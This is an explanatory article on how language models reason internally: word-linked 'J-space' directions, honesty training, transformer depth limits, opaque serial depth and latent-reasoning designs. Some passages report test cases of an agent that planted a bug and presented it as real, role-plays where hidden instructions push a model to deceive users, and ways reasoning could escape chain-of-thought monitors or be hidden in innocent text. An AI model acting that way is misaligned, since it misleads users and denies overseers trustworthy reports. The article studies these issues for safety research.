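Sonnet 4.5 still wrote fluently, and its scores hardly changed on multiple-choice questions, judging grammar and sentiment, or finding answers in a passage. But with the widest band of layers removed, its accuracy on two-step questions fell to almost zero. Its performance on translation, summaries, analogies, sonnets and trivia questions fell below that of the smaller Haiku 4.5. Its accuracy on school maths problems fell much less when it could write out its steps, presumably because it then had less to keep track of internally.

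The researchers call the surviving tasks automatic and say the others need flexible reasoning. This division doesn't fit perfectly, since many trivia questions only require recalling one fact. Most of the surviving tasks also let the model choose between options or copy from a text, while most of the damaged ones required it to find its own words. Removing directions linked to words might make finding words harder, even when a task needs little reasoning.

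A better comparison uses the same information for different tasks. The researchers gave the model passages in Spanish and swapped "Spanish" for "French" in the J-space. When asked to name the passage's language, the model answered French, and when asked for a famous author in that language, it named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez. But when asked to continue the passage, it kept writing in Spanish. It still detected when a French sentence interrupted the Spanish text.

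The result was even clearer for line lengths, which models can track along a curve in their hidden states. When the model continued a text with fixed-width lines, it broke them in about the right places even though no numbers appeared in the J-space. When the researchers asked for the number of characters in a line, numbers appeared there. Replacing numbers in the forties with numbers in the sixties then changed an answer of 46 to 65, but the same replacement did not affect where the model broke its lines. The model apparently puts the count into words only when it has to report it or use it for something new.

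Putting something into the J-space doesn't necessarily change the rest of the hidden state either. When the model read JavaScript code and was told to imagine it was Python, the word "python" rose in the lists. But a Python-code probe that excluded the J-space barely responded, though it responded strongly to real Python code.

Much of what lies outside the J-space seems to be bookkeeping. The researchers compared the J-space with features they had found by a method that doesn't rely on the vocabulary. Excluding features that simply prepare the next token, at most about 15% lay close to the J-space. Some of the rest tracked details such as the first digit of a page range in a citation or the variable in a loop that counts down.

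### Training a model by interrupting it

If a model reasons silently with representations of words it might write, changing what it would write should also change how it reasons, even when it never writes those words. The Anthropic team tested this on Haiku 4.5 with a method called counterfactual reflection training:

1. They took 10,000 tasks from Claude's usual training environments, let the model start on each one and stopped it partway through.
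2. They added a question such as "What's the most honest thing you can do right now?"
3. The model wrote an answer of two to four paragraphs, with the help of twenty principles from Anthropic's constitution, a document about how Claude should behave.
4. They removed the principles and trained the model to write the same answer from the unfinished task and the question. Only the tokens of this answer counted in the training penalty.

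They then tested the model without interrupting it. In 27 transcripts, an agent had failed to find a software bug and planted one itself, and the model had to summarise the agent's progress. The model's average score fell from 0.25 to 0.07, on a scale from 0 (openly admitting the bug was planted) to 1 (presenting it as real). In 100 role-plays, hidden instructions told the model to mislead the user, for example by exaggerating a legal risk to earn higher fees. Its average deception score fell from 0.38 to 0.05.

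After training, words such as "ethical", "honestly" and "truth" appeared more often in the J-space before the model had written anything. In the first test, when the researchers removed 176 directions of this kind, the trained model's dishonesty score rose from 0.07 to 0.22, close to its level before training. Removing the same directions from the original model made no difference. In the second test, removing 63 directions raised the trained model's score from 0.05 to 0.23, but also raised the original model's from 0.38 to 0.48. More than half of the trained model's increase may therefore be unrelated to the training.

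Nanda considers this weak evidence for the J-space in particular, because other theories about language models could have suggested the same training. Reading thousands of pages about honesty might make a model more honest in any case. But in the removal experiment, most of the improvement depended on directions tied to words, at least in the first test.

This is direct evidence that training a model's use of language can change what happens inside it. The researchers trained only what the model would write if someone asked, and this changed both what it represented and what it did when nobody asked. Rofin and colleagues measured in Othello-GPT how training on later tokens affects what a model computes at earlier positions. Through the same effect, training a model to write a reflection may also change what it computes while it is still working on the task.

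### Looking for thoughts that have no word

The Jacobian lens can only find concepts for which the vocabulary has a single token. "Photosynthesis", for example, appears as the fragment "phot", and "blackmail" as "black". A concept that no token approximates might not appear at all.

The researchers addressed this with a second method, the template lens, which covers about 12,700 common words of any length. For each word, Claude wrote short passages that lead up to it without using it. The word's direction is the average hidden state at the end of these passages, adjusted for what passages for other words have in common. The Jacobian lens got much worse at finding an intermediate concept as the concept's name took up more tokens, while the template lens did about equally well with one token or four. When a question asked for the nationality of the composer of *Swan Lake*, swapping Tchaikovsky's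 direction for Beethoven's changed the answer from Russian to German. However, like the tuned lens, the template lens sometimes skips ahead to the final answer. A third method looks for whole phrases.

All three methods still look for language, so none of them can identify a thought that has no verbal description. The reasoning tests have a similar limitation, because every step they look for has a name, such as "spider" or "China". They show that the model uses representations tied to words when suitable words exist, but not how it reasons when there are none.

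Nanda's team found preliminary evidence that a model's vocabulary may limit what researchers can see of its internal reasoning. They built a Jacobian lens for Qwen 3.6 27B, an open model whose vocabulary includes some whole Chinese phrases as single tokens. In the lens's output, tokens meaning "what does it mean" and "this sentence" appeared where a text was ambiguous, for example at the line break that first suggests it is a poem. Weakening the directions for these tokens seemed to affect how the model interpreted the text, though Nanda chose the examples of changed output by hand. He suspects that models with mainly English vocabularies do something similar but have no single token that would reveal it.

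In the collection by Dehaene and colleagues, Patrick Butlin and colleagues at Eleos AI Research, which studies whether AI systems could be conscious, point out that the lens has separate directions for "Dog", "DOG" and the French "chien". The model may need only one for all three. It might also have a direction for a sheepdog, or separate directions for a dog that acts and a dog that is acted on. The last two would resemble the combinations of words and roles that McCoy and colleagues found in GPT-OSS. The Anthropic team also acknowledge that a list containing "spider", "legs" and "eight" doesn't show how the model connects them.

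One of the team's own measurements suggests that token directions are only an approximation. In some middle layers, the features most closely aligned with the J-space affected the next layer even more strongly than the token directions did. The model's real units of reasoning may therefore be close to words but not identical to them.

### Discrete, but not necessarily verbal

The Anthropic team compare the J-space to the workspace in global workspace theory. According to this theory, specialised systems do most of the human brain's work unconsciously, and people become aware of information when it enters a shared workspace that all these systems can use. In *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* (Dehaene and Naccache, 2026), two neuroscientists who helped develop the theory agree that there are many parallels. They are particularly interested in the J-space's "spiky" activity,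 in which a few tokens score far above the rest. They would expect this from a continuous system that imitates discrete symbols.

They also asked for a test of whether concepts enter the J-space gradually or all at once, and the Anthropic team added one. The team replaced a country's name in a sentence with a mixture of the vectors for two countries. In the early layers, the hidden state changed in proportion to the mixture. From about 38% of the way through the layers, it was usually close to one country or the other, even when the mixture was balanced. The rest of the hidden state also settled on one country, but more slowly and less sharply.

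This makes the J-space look more symbolic than the curves models use for numbers and line lengths. But the symbols needn't be words. Dehaene and Naccache think human conscious thought uses an internal code with symbols and grammar that we also use for mathematics and music. Human awareness also includes images and other content without words, whereas the J-space is defined as a set of directions linked to words.

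### How well the findings hold up in an open model

Most of the evidence comes from Claude models, which outsiders cannot examine in the same way. Nanda's replication on Qwen 3.6 27B gave mixed results:

- Swapping the item the model was thinking of had a weak effect in the expected direction.
- Telling the model to hold something in mind worked moderately well.
- The multilingual tests succeeded, both for finding the intermediate word and for changing the answer.
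- In two-step questions, swapping the intermediate concept worked, but swapping the answer always worked better. The model may therefore not have reasoned in two steps at all. If the directions for France and Paris are related in a simple way, changing one would also change the other.
- The tests with poetry and arithmetic failed.

Nanda says the failures could be due to experimental mistakes or the model's weaker abilities, and that his two-step questions may have been too easy. He is convinced that models have some kind of working memory for intermediate results and that the lens gives partial access to it. But the claim that silent reasoning runs through words has much less support for open models than for Claude.

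### Why words at all?

Nanda suggests an explanation that doesn't require models to think in language. Many parts of a network need to exchange concepts such as "basketball", and they can do so only if they all use the same direction for it. Almost any direction would work, but whenever the model writes "basketball", training strengthens a direction that leads to that token, which makes it a natural choice. The word would then serve as a shared label for the concept, while most of what the model knows about basketball could be stored elsewhere.

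This fits the Claude results. Multi-step reasoning with nameable concepts appears to depend heavily on directions tied to words, probably because training rewards the model for producing words. A model that has learned to predict text has a J-space even before any training as an assistant. Much of the processing outside the J-space seems to need no words, including the processing used to write fluently and place line breaks, and the model can keep doing these things correctly when the words in its J-space are wrong.

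The Anthropic team offer a similar explanation, based on the fact that a language model can produce only tokens. They therefore predict that a model that can also generate images might develop a visual part of its workspace, with content that can't be described compactly in words.

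## How much can a model work out without writing anything?

A model that reasons without writing still works in steps, whether or not it uses words internally. If it has to identify an animal as a spider before it can recall how many legs the animal has, the second step has to happen in a later layer than the first. A standard transformer has a fixed number of layers, so it can carry out only a limited number of steps that depend on earlier ones before it produces the next token.

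A longer prompt gives the model more positions to compute at, but no more layers. Within a forward pass, information moves forward through the text and up through the layers, but never back down. Any chain of dependent steps from the prompt to the next token therefore passes through each layer at most once, however long the prompt is. This design makes training fast because a computer can process every position in a layer at the same time.

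### Following five balls

Merrill, Petty and Sabharwal (2024), in *The Illusion of State in State-Space Models*, give an example of a task that seems to need many steps in a row. A text describes a long series of swaps between pairs of numbered balls and then asks where ball 5 is. Suppose there are five balls, and each starts in the place that has its number. The first three swaps might go like this:

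| Instruction | Balls in places 1 to 5 |
|---|---|
| Start | 1 2 3 4 5 |
| Swap balls 1 and 3 | 3 2 1 4 5 |
| Swap balls 3 and 5 | 5 2 1 4 3 |
| Swap balls 4 and 2 | 5 4 1 2 3 |

Ball 5 ends up in place 1. If the first two swaps had come in the opposite order, it would have ended up in place 3. By contrast, order doesn't matter when someone flips a light switch many times, and it is enough to count the flips and check whether the total is odd.

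A team of helpers could follow the balls faster than one person. One helper works out the combined effect of the first two swaps while another does the same for the next two, and so on down the list. They then keep combining the results in pairs until one is left. This takes ten rounds for 1,000 swaps and twenty for a million. The number of rounds still grows with the length of the list, and nobody knows a practical way to avoid this.

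The same problem arises in more familiar tasks, such as following the variables in a program, the pieces in a chess game recorded only by start and end squares, or the coins that people trade in a story. *(How) Do Language Models Track State?* (2025) explains that any tracking task in a large family can be converted into this one if there are at least five objects, so a shortcut for five balls would also give a shortcut for every task in that family.

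### Circuits that stay shallow

Computer scientists study such questions with circuits, which are networks of simple operations called gates. The depth of a circuit is the number of gates on the longest path from an input to the output. It measures how long the computation takes if any number of gates can work at once.

TC⁰ is the class of problems that circuits can solve at a fixed depth, however long the input is. The circuits may use NOT gates, along with AND, OR and threshold gates that take any number of inputs. A threshold gate checks whether at least a certain number of its inputs are 1. The number of gates can grow only polynomially with the length of the input, for example as its square or cube. These circuits can add up a long list of numbers, and a single threshold gate can decide a majority vote among a million ballots.

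Merrill and Sabharwal (2022), in *The Parallelism Tradeoff*, proved that a transformer that answers immediately after reading a text can solve only problems in TC⁰. The proof replaces each layer with a circuit of fixed depth, and because the number of layers is also fixed, so is the total depth. It assumes that the number of bits in each number inside the model grows at most with the logarithm of the text's length. Real models are more limited still, because they use the same number of bits for every text. Earlier proofs that transformers could compute anything had assumed unlimited precision, which lets a model store unlimited information in one number.

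The proof doesn't quite settle the case of the five balls. That problem is in NC¹, the class of problems that circuits of two-input gates can solve at a depth that grows with the logarithm of the input's length. Most experts believe, but nobody has proved, that some problems in NC¹ are outside TC⁰. If they are right, tracking the balls is one of those problems, and no transformer of fixed depth can do it for lists of every length. *Depth Lower Bounds for ReLU Networks with Binary Inputs* (2026) notes that strong limits are unknown even for threshold circuits of depth three. According to Kolaitis and Sengupta, TC⁰ might still contain every problem that an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time.

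Merrill and Sabharwal also point out that the limit applies only when lists can be arbitrarily long. Ten rounds are enough for 1,000 swaps, and large models have several dozen layers, so the theorem doesn't rule out such a model handling a list that long.

Trained models often fail much earlier. Merrill and colleagues found that transformers with a fixed number of layers did not learn to combine such rearrangements, while a simple recurrent network, which updates a hidden state at every token, learned to do so with one layer. In *The Lagrangian Brain* (2026), transformers with two and six layers got at most 14.4% of sequences of 40 rearrangements exactly right, although they had trained on sequences of that length. Combining 40 rearrangements in pairs takes six rounds, so too little depth may explain why the two-layer model failed, but probably not the whole result. A model that repeated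 its layers once for every symbol had enough depth and still made errors, so training may not find a procedure even when the model has room for it.

### What writing adds

If a model can write, it can follow the swaps one at a time instead of all in one forward pass. It can write "32145" after the first swap, "52143" after the second and "54123" after the third. Each line depends only on the previous line and one new swap, so the work per line stays the same however many swaps there are. According to *Reasoning with Latent Thoughts* (2025), a transformer with only one or two layers can do this.

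Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, worked out how the power of a transformer depends on the number of tokens it writes before answering. The middle column gives a rough idea of the amounts for a prompt of 1,000 tokens:

| Growth of the written steps | For 1,000 tokens | What the model can do |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | Only problems in TC⁰ |
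| Logarithmic | About 10 | Little or nothing more |
| Linear | About 1,000 | Follow the swaps, and any other system with a fixed number of states |
| Quadratic | About 1,000,000 | Find out whether one-way roads connect two towns |
| Any polynomial | Varies | Every problem solvable in polynomial time, and no others |

The proof shows how a transformer can imitate a Turing machine, an idealised computer that reads and writes symbols on a long tape. The chain of thought serves as the machine's memory, and each token records one step, including the symbol the machine wrote and the direction it moved. To work out which symbol is at the machine's current position, the transformer adds up all the moves so far to get that position, finds the last step at which the machine was there, and reads the symbol it wrote then.

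This result depends on an idealised model in which attention gives equal weight to the positions it selects and none to the rest, and each position attends only to earlier positions, not to itself. Each part of a layer must also be able to select a portion of the hidden state and rescale it separately. The precision is allowed to grow with the logarithm of the combined length of the prompt and the written steps. The researchers chose the weights themselves, so the result doesn't show that training would find them. A polynomial number of steps can also be very large, and even a million forward passes through a large model would take a lot of computation.

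*Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (2024) adds some evidence from training. In its tests on four arithmetic problems, transformers needed a chain of thought to solve the three that required many steps in a row.

This limit comes from the number of steps the model can run, not from what language can express. The swaps, the question and the answer are easy to put into words. Five balls have 120 possible arrangements, so recording one takes about 7 bits, well within the 17 bits that a single token can carry. The hidden states can hold far more, but that doesn't give the model more steps. Writing relieves the limit because it carries a result from the top layer back to the bottom, where the model can run all its layers again. In principle a vector could carry the result instead, and some architectures feed hidden states back in this way.

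Merrill and colleagues proved that popular state-space models such as Mamba are also confined to TC⁰, even though they update a running state at each token. Their updates are simple enough for a shallow circuit to compute many of them at once. Merrill and Sabharwal speculate that any design as easy to run in parallel as a transformer will have similar limits.

### Measuring the unreadable stretches

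A chain of thought divides a long computation into short stretches, with something readable after each one. Jonah Brown-Cohen, David Lindner and Rohin Shah of Google DeepMind proposed a way to measure those stretches in *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (March 2026). Opaque serial depth is the length of the longest computation between two points that people can read. The measure helps people who monitor AI systems by reading their chains of thought, because a model with a low depth can do less reasoning that never appears there.

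To calculate it, the researchers treat the model as a circuit in which each gate either combines two numbers, for example by adding or multiplying them, or applies a function to one number. Adding many numbers therefore takes several steps, unlike in TC⁰, where a gate can take any number of inputs. Their worked example is a small network with one input, two layers of four units each, and one output:

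- In the first layer, each unit multiplies the input by a weight and then replaces the result with zero if it is negative. That makes 2 steps.
- In the second layer, each unit multiplies four numbers by weights, which takes 1 step because it can do all four at once. Adding the four products in pairs takes 2 steps, and replacing negative results takes 1 more, which makes 4.
- The output multiplies four numbers by weights and adds them up, which makes 3.

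The total is 2 + 4 + 3 = 9. Widening each layer from four units to 1,024 would raise it only to 25, because each sum would take 10 steps instead of 2.

For Google's Gemma 3 models, the researchers calculated that the depth is at most 4,490 for the version with 1 billion parameters, 6,206 for 4 billion, 8,754 for 12 billion and 11,662 for 27 billion. These figures are for texts of the maximum length, but length has little effect. The formula for the largest model is 11,322 + 20 × log₂ T, where T is the number of tokens, so going from 1,024 tokens to 131,072 raises the result only from 11,522 to 11,662.

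These figures are upper bounds on depth, not measures of what the models can do. The true depth is that of the shallowest circuit of reasonable size that computes the same function, and nobody knows how to find that circuit for a large network. Any circuit that computes the function gives an upper bound, and a deeper circuit gives a looser one. The researchers' automatic calculator gave 14,856 for the 27-billion-parameter model, 27% more than their calculation by hand. The calculation doesn't use the trained weights, so randomizing the weights of a model that can do mathematics wouldn't change its bound. Each step is a single operation such as an addition, which is much smaller than a step of reasoning.

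### One model with two depths

The result also depends on which points count as readable, and this can make a large difference for a model like Google's DiffusionGemma, released in 2026. It starts with a block of 256 random tokens and revises the whole block up to 48 times, instead of writing one token after another. Between rounds it passes on the current tokens and, for each position, an average of token vectors weighted by the probability the model gives each token. If it gives "cat" 60% and "dog" 40%, the average is 0.6 times the vector for "cat" plus 0.4 times the vector for "dog".

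Engels, McDougall and colleagues (2026), in *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?*, calculated the depth both ways and compared it with the Gemma 4 model that uses the same basic network:

| Model | Upper bound on opaque serial depth | Compared with Gemma 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 | 21,235 | 1 |
| DiffusionGemma, if people can read what passes between rounds | 23,571 | 1.1 times |
| DiffusionGemma, if they can't | 608,016 | 28.6 times |

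The highest figure assumes the model runs all 48 rounds. It usually stops after 12 to 16, which would make the figure about a third as large.

To test whether people can read what passes between rounds, the researchers kept only the information about the eight most probable tokens at each position, or only about tokens with a probability above 3%. Either way, the model did as well as before on tests of programming, mathematics and science. Most of the tokens kept under the 3% rule were guesses at the final text at that position or nearby. Many of the top eight were unintelligible, probably because the first token often had nearly all the probability and the other seven were arbitrary.

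This is good evidence that the lower figure is right for DiffusionGemma. Engels and colleagues warn that the result depends on this model's design, which pulls the vectors towards those for ordinary tokens. A different design, or a lot of training that rewards only correct answers, could make the vectors much harder to read. Reading each intermediate state also doesn't explain how the model got from one to the next, and DiffusionGemma can revise early words in light of later ones.

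Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026), in *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*, use a rule that can be applied without examining the finished model. A point counts as readable if the model learned to produce human material there, such as text or code, and if later changes have neither added new kinds of output nor given the old ones a completely different use. By this rule DiffusionGemma has a high depth, because its vectors are not text. But a chain of thought that training has turned into gibberish still counts as readable. The researchers accept this because they want developers to be able to calculate the depth before training a model.

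For a standard transformer with L layers, d numbers in each hidden state and a text of S tokens, they estimate the depth as

L × (4 log₂ d + log₂ S + 17),

with both logarithms rounded up. A model with 32 layers, 4,096 numbers per hidden state and a text of 131,072 tokens gets 32 × (48 + 17 + 17) = 2,624. Doubling the width raises this to only 2,752, while doubling the number of layers doubles it. Their gates can do more in one step than those in the Gemma 3 calculation, so the two sets of figures aren't comparable.

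Sheffield and colleagues found that no open model that reasons in text has a depth above 17,000, and that depth has grown slowly in recent years. The leading companies keep the depth of their models secret, though OpenAI's chief scientist has said that the depth of its current models, including Astra, is within a factor of two of GPT-4's.

### What models do without notes

Early experiments tested whether a model could benefit from extra, meaningless tokens. In 2024, Jacob Pfau, William Merrill and Samuel Bowman trained small transformers to produce a row of dots before answering. On some artificial problems, such as finding three numbers in a list that add up to zero, the dots helped the models find answers they otherwise missed. But the models needed specially designed training to learn to use the dots.

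A dot carries no intermediate result back to the first layer, so it can't replace writing out the arrangement of the balls. It gives the model another position at which to compute in parallel with the others, which can help it check many combinations at once, but it doesn't add any layers.

*Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* is the most extensive measurement of what models can do without a chain of thought (CoT). In 2026, Ward, Gould, Woodruff and their colleagues tested 14 models, from GPT-2 to GPT-5.5, on 43 sets of questions in areas such as mathematics, programming and general knowledge. They used instructions and limits on the output format to keep the models from writing any reasoning before they answered.

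The researchers compared each model's success with the time people need to answer the same questions with a calculator, pencil and paper. Some of these times came from existing data or small trials, and Claude Opus 4.7 estimated the others. A model typically solves most of the questions that people answer quickly and few of those that take people longer, so the researchers fitted a curve to find the human answer time at which the model's success rate is 50%.

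For GPT-5.5, that time was about three minutes. It has doubled about every 373 days since 2019, with a wide 95% interval of 167 to 691 days. If the trend continued, it would reach about 7 minutes by 2028 and 25 minutes by 2030. The tests don't include Astra, which OpenAI released later in 2026.

A second measure used tokens in place of human time. An older OpenAI model, o3-mini, tried each question eight times, and the measure was the fewest reasoning tokens it used in a successful attempt. Without writing out any reasoning, GPT-5.5 could answer about half of the questions that took o3-mini around 1,500 tokens. The token count at which models can answer half of the questions has doubled about every 437 days, with an interval from 341 to 571.

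The result doesn't show that GPT-5.5 silently carries out the equivalent of 1,500 written steps, because the model may remember facts that o3-mini had to work out, or know a shorter method, and much of a chain of thought is repetition and checking. Three minutes of human work may also contain few steps that depend on each other. Ward and colleagues acknowledge that some of their questions test recall, but think the result mostly reflects reasoning. They consider it a lower limit on what models can do unseen, since answering immediately is unusual for models trained to reason in text, and a model could also learn to hide reasoning in text that looks innocent.

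Models have progressed about twice as fast when they can write than when they can't. The AI evaluation group METR found that the length of the software tasks models can complete with a chain of thought doubled every 182 days. The trends with and without writing separated after GPT-4, and Ward and colleagues attribute most of the progress since then to written reasoning.

Models' performance without writing has doubled every 373 days since 2019, a more than hundredfold increase, while the number of layers in open models has barely grown in recent years. Most of the recent improvement therefore probably comes from models using their layers better, through more knowledge and better shortcuts. The number of layers still limits how well models do on tasks like tracking the balls, but on many other tasks they seem to have performed well below what their depth allows.

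## Would models reason better if their thoughts did not pass through words?

When a model writes out its reasoning, each result has to fit into a token to get back to the first layer. Several research groups have built models that send back vectors instead of tokens, or alongside them. The results so far are mixed, partly because tokens also have advantages.

### What gets back to the bottom

The KV cache also carries results forward, but only to higher layers. At layer ℓ of position t, according to Wang and colleagues, a model can read the states

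{(t′, ℓ′) : t′ < t and ℓ′ < ℓ},

which are the states at earlier positions t′ and lower layers ℓ′.

Suppose a model with 32 layers reads about an animal that spins webs and identifies it as a spider in layer 20. Layers 21 to 32 can use that result at later positions. But if layer 10 stores the number of legs a spider has, it can't use a result from layer 20. The model then has to write "spider", so that the word enters at the first layer, or identify the animal again before layer 10.

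This restriction lets a computer train a model on every position in a text in parallel. But a model has to generate text one token at a time, and it finishes every layer for one token before starting the next. Wang and colleagues argue that the restriction has no benefit during generation.

### Feeding the last vector back

The best-known early attempt to remove the restriction is Coconut, short for "chain of continuous thought". Hao, Sukhbaatar and colleagues (2024), in *Training Large Language Models to Reason in a Continuous Latent Space*, built it from GPT-2, a small model with 124 million parameters. It works as follows:

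1. The model reads the question as ordinary tokens, followed by a marker that starts latent reasoning.
2. It runs a forward pass but doesn't choose a token. The final hidden state becomes the input vector for the next position.
3. It repeats this a fixed number of times, for example six.
4. A second marker switches it back to tokens, and it writes the answer.

The model learns this in stages. It first trains on written solutions. The researchers then replace the first written step with one or more latent steps, then the first two steps, and so on. The training penalty counts only the text that remains, so the vectors need only help the model predict that text, not reproduce the deleted words.

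*Are Latent Reasoning Models Easily Interpretable?* (Dilgren and Wiegreffe, 2026) repeated the experiment and got accuracies close to the original. It also tested CODI, a later method that trains a latent reasoner to match a hidden state of a model that writes its steps. The table shows the paper's results for GPT-2, with the average number of tokens, including latent steps, in brackets.

| | School maths | PrOntoQA | ProsQA |
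|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate answer | 16.8% (3) | 87.9% (3) | 76.0% (10) |
| Written reasoning | 41.6% (31) | 99.3% (93) | 74.2% (52) |
| Coconut | 33.1% (9) | 99.0% (9) | 98.0% (16) |
| CODI | 42.2% (12) | 95.1% (12) | 81.6% (18) |

PrOntoQA and ProsQA are sets of logic puzzles. Each puzzle lists statements of the form "every A is a B" and asks which category something belongs to. ProsQA puzzles have more dead ends.

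Coconut used far fewer tokens than written reasoning on all three tests, but it did much better only on ProsQA and clearly worse at maths. Hao and colleagues argue that it did better on ProsQA because a vector could represent several branches at once and let the model rule them out later, as in breadth-first search. A model that writes its steps has to commit to one branch, and when the written-reasoning model chose badly, it often invented a link that wasn't in the list.

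### Running the same layers again

A looped transformer passes its hidden states through the same layers several times before it chooses a token. *To Make Language Models Work Better, Researchers Sidestep Language*, an article in Quanta Magazine, describes a 3.5-billion-parameter model that Tom Goldstein's team at the University of Maryland trained from scratch. Of its eight layers, the first two process the input, the next four form a block the model can repeat, and the last two predict the token. With 25 passes through the block, the calculation is 2 + 25 × 4 + 2 = 104 layers deep.

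The model stops looping when another pass hardly changes the vectors. It used about 3.5 more passes on questions about moral scenarios than on high-school maths, although the team hadn't trained it to do so. It solved about 28% of elementary maths problems, compared with 4% for OLMo-7B, an older model with twice as many parameters. Both scores are very low by current standards.

Looping gives the model more steps for each token, but the result of the last pass still reaches the first layer of the next position only as a token.

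### Sending back both the token and the vector

The full-bandwidth transformer, which Wang and colleagues at Microsoft and several universities published in August 2026, widens that path. It still chooses a token at every step. The next input then combines the token's vector e with the final hidden state h from the previous position:

input = (Wᴴh) ⊙ σ(Wᴳe)

Wᴴ and Wᴳ are learned matrices, σ maps each number to a value between 0 and 1, and ⊙ multiplies two vectors number by number. The hidden state supplies the content, and the token determines how much of each number is kept. For example, if Wᴴh is (2, −1, 3) and the token's part is (0.9, 0.5, 0.1), the input is (1.8, −0.5, 0.3). This calculation adds less than 1% to the computation for each token.

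Training is difficult because each input now depends on the final hidden state at the previous position. Processing a text one position at a time would be far too slow, so Wang and colleagues approximate it with several passes over the whole text. The first is an ordinary forward pass. For the second, they shift all the final hidden states one position to the right, combine them with the tokens there, and run every position again in parallel. Each later pass does the same with the results of the one before, so k passes train the model on k − 1 steps of feedback.

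They trained models with 1 billion parameters on up to 400 billion tokens, using a single pass for the first 75% of training and adding the extra passes only near the end. The next table shows scores after brief further training on following instructions. The first three columns are for a single model with the same weights.

| Test | Feedback off | Feedback on | Feedback on, prompt processed twice | Ordinary model, 400 billion tokens | Ordinary model, 1 trillion tokens |
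|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| School maths (GSM8K) | 68.1% | 70.7% | 73.1% | 68.4% | 70.1% |
| Harder maths (MATH-500) | 45.4% | 49.0% | 48.8% | 46.4% | 47.4% |
| Programming (HumanEval) | 45.7% | 46.4% | 48.8% | 44.9% | 50.0% |
| Programming (MBPP) | 40.2% | 41.4% | 42.3% | 40.3% | 41.9% |

Turning on the feedback improved all four scores. Wang and colleagues estimate that the overall gain is about what an ordinary model would get from 1.5 times as many training tokens. But because of the extra passes, training the model in the table took as much computation as an ordinary run on 600 billion tokens, and a less demanding version took as much as one on 512 billion. The design therefore mainly helps a model learn more from a given amount of text, and its savings in computation are much smaller.

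Xiong, Chen and colleagues (2026) found a smaller gain in an independent comparison. They used the full-bandwidth design to train a different kind of model, with 1.6 billion parameters but only 61 million active for any one token. The feedback improved the model as much as training on 1.18 times as many tokens would. Their own design, which lets every layer read all the deeper layers at the previous position, matched the effect of 1.38 times as many. It needed about 25% more training computation, and they acknowledge that using that computation to train a larger ordinary model would work about as well.

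They also tested which layer's result is most useful to send back. The best was the seventh of 8 blocks of layers in one model and the eighth of 10 in another. They suggest that the last block's result is specialised for predicting the next token, which the next position receives anyway.

Other groups have reported gains from similar designs. *Latent Recurrent Transformer* (Huang, He and colleagues, 2026) sends one high layer's state to the layers of the next position. Its models, with 1.3 and 2.1 billion parameters, predict text as well as a transformer that loops three times, but take only 9% longer per token than an ordinary one. ByteDance's *Recycler* (2026) adds the previous hidden state to the next input and continues to do so during reinforcement learning. Its models outperformed ordinary ones with two to three times as many parameters.

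Feedback of this kind changes how much information passes from one forward pass to the next, but it doesn't let a model compute for more steps in a row. Wang and colleagues point out that a model with L layers that writes T tokens can carry out a chain of calculations about T × L layers long, with or without the feedback. The feedback also changes how much of that chain people can read. An ordinary chain of thought has to go through a token after every L layers, but a vector can now bypass the token, so opaque serial depth can rise even though total depth doesn't.

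### Parallel steps and random choices

Xu and Sato (2026), in *A Formal Comparison Between Chain of Thought and Latent Thought*, prove that each kind of reasoning has an advantage. They describe a problem as a computation graph, in which each operation is a point with arrows from the results it needs. The graph's size is its number of points, and its depth is the length of the longest path from an input to the answer.

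Take ((2 + 3) × (4 + 2)) − ((6 − 2) × (1 + 1)). It has seven operations, but some don't depend on each other, so the longest path has only three:

| Step | Written reasoning | Latent reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 + 3 = 5 | 5, 6, 4 and 2 |
| 2 | 4 + 2 = 6 | 30 and 8 |
| 3 | 5 × 6 = 30 | 22 |
| 4 | 6 − 2 = 4 | |
| 5 | 1 + 1 = 2 | |
| 6 | 4 × 2 = 8 | |
| 7 | 30 − 8 = 22 | |

A model that writes one result at a time needs steps in proportion to the size of the computation graph. A latent reasoner can hold all the results of a level in its vectors, so it needs iterations only in proportion to the graph's depth. Adding 1,024 numbers in pairs takes 1,023 written steps or 10 latent ones.

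The latent reasoner needs a bigger network to finish in fewer steps. In the theorem for written reasoning, the number of parameters depends only on how hard a single operation is. For latent reasoning, Xu and Sato multiply that number by the size of the graph, because the network has to carry out many operations in parallel. They also allow a different network for each input length. The theorem for latent reasoning therefore shows that a large enough latent reasoner exists, but not that a particular model can solve any problem in so few steps.

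They also show that written reasoning can solve fewer problems than latent reasoning when both get the same small number of steps, assuming that deeper circuits of this type can solve more problems, which is widely believed but unproved. Suppose a problem has n = 1,024 inputs, so that log₂ n is 10, and each kind of model gets 10² = 100 steps. The latent reasoner can evaluate circuits around 100 levels deep. The written steps can be divided into ten groups of log n steps, and each group adds no more than a circuit of fixed depth, so all 100 steps can do no more than about ten of these circuits run in sequence. These figures are only illustrative, because the theorem is about how the amounts grow. With enough steps, written reasoning can solve the same problems.

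Written reasoning has the advantage when a problem calls for random choices. For example, the formula "A and B, or C and not D" is satisfied by 7 of the 16 ways to make its four letters true or false. With 100 letters there are too many combinations to check, but a program can try random ones and use the share that satisfy the formula to estimate how many do in total. More refined methods give good estimates even when solutions are rare. For any error ε and risk of failure δ, the estimate is within a factor of 1 ± ε of the true count with probability at least 1 − δ, and the running time is polynomial in the length of the formula, 1/ε and log(1/δ).

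A model that samples its tokens can use such methods because each sampled token is a random choice. A latent reasoner as Xu and Sato define it makes no random choices between output tokens. They prove that, if randomness helps with approximate counting, written reasoning can solve some counting problem that latent reasoning cannot solve in any polynomial number of steps. That assumption is also unproved. Adding random numbers to the hidden states would presumably give a latent reasoner the same ability, so the advantage has little to do with words.

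In their experiments, Xu and Sato used looped transformers for latent reasoning because they were easier to train than Coconut:

| Task | 4 loops | 8 loops | 8 written steps | 64 written steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Combining 64 rearrangements | 0.8% | 100% | 0.8% | 100% |
| Deciding whether two points in a network are connected | 95.8% | 99.0% | 81.0% | 100% |
| Evaluating arithmetic expressions | 99.4% | 99.7% | 47.3% | 82.5% |
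| Counting the edits that turn one string into another | 72.9% | 90.7% | 76.5% | 94.8% |

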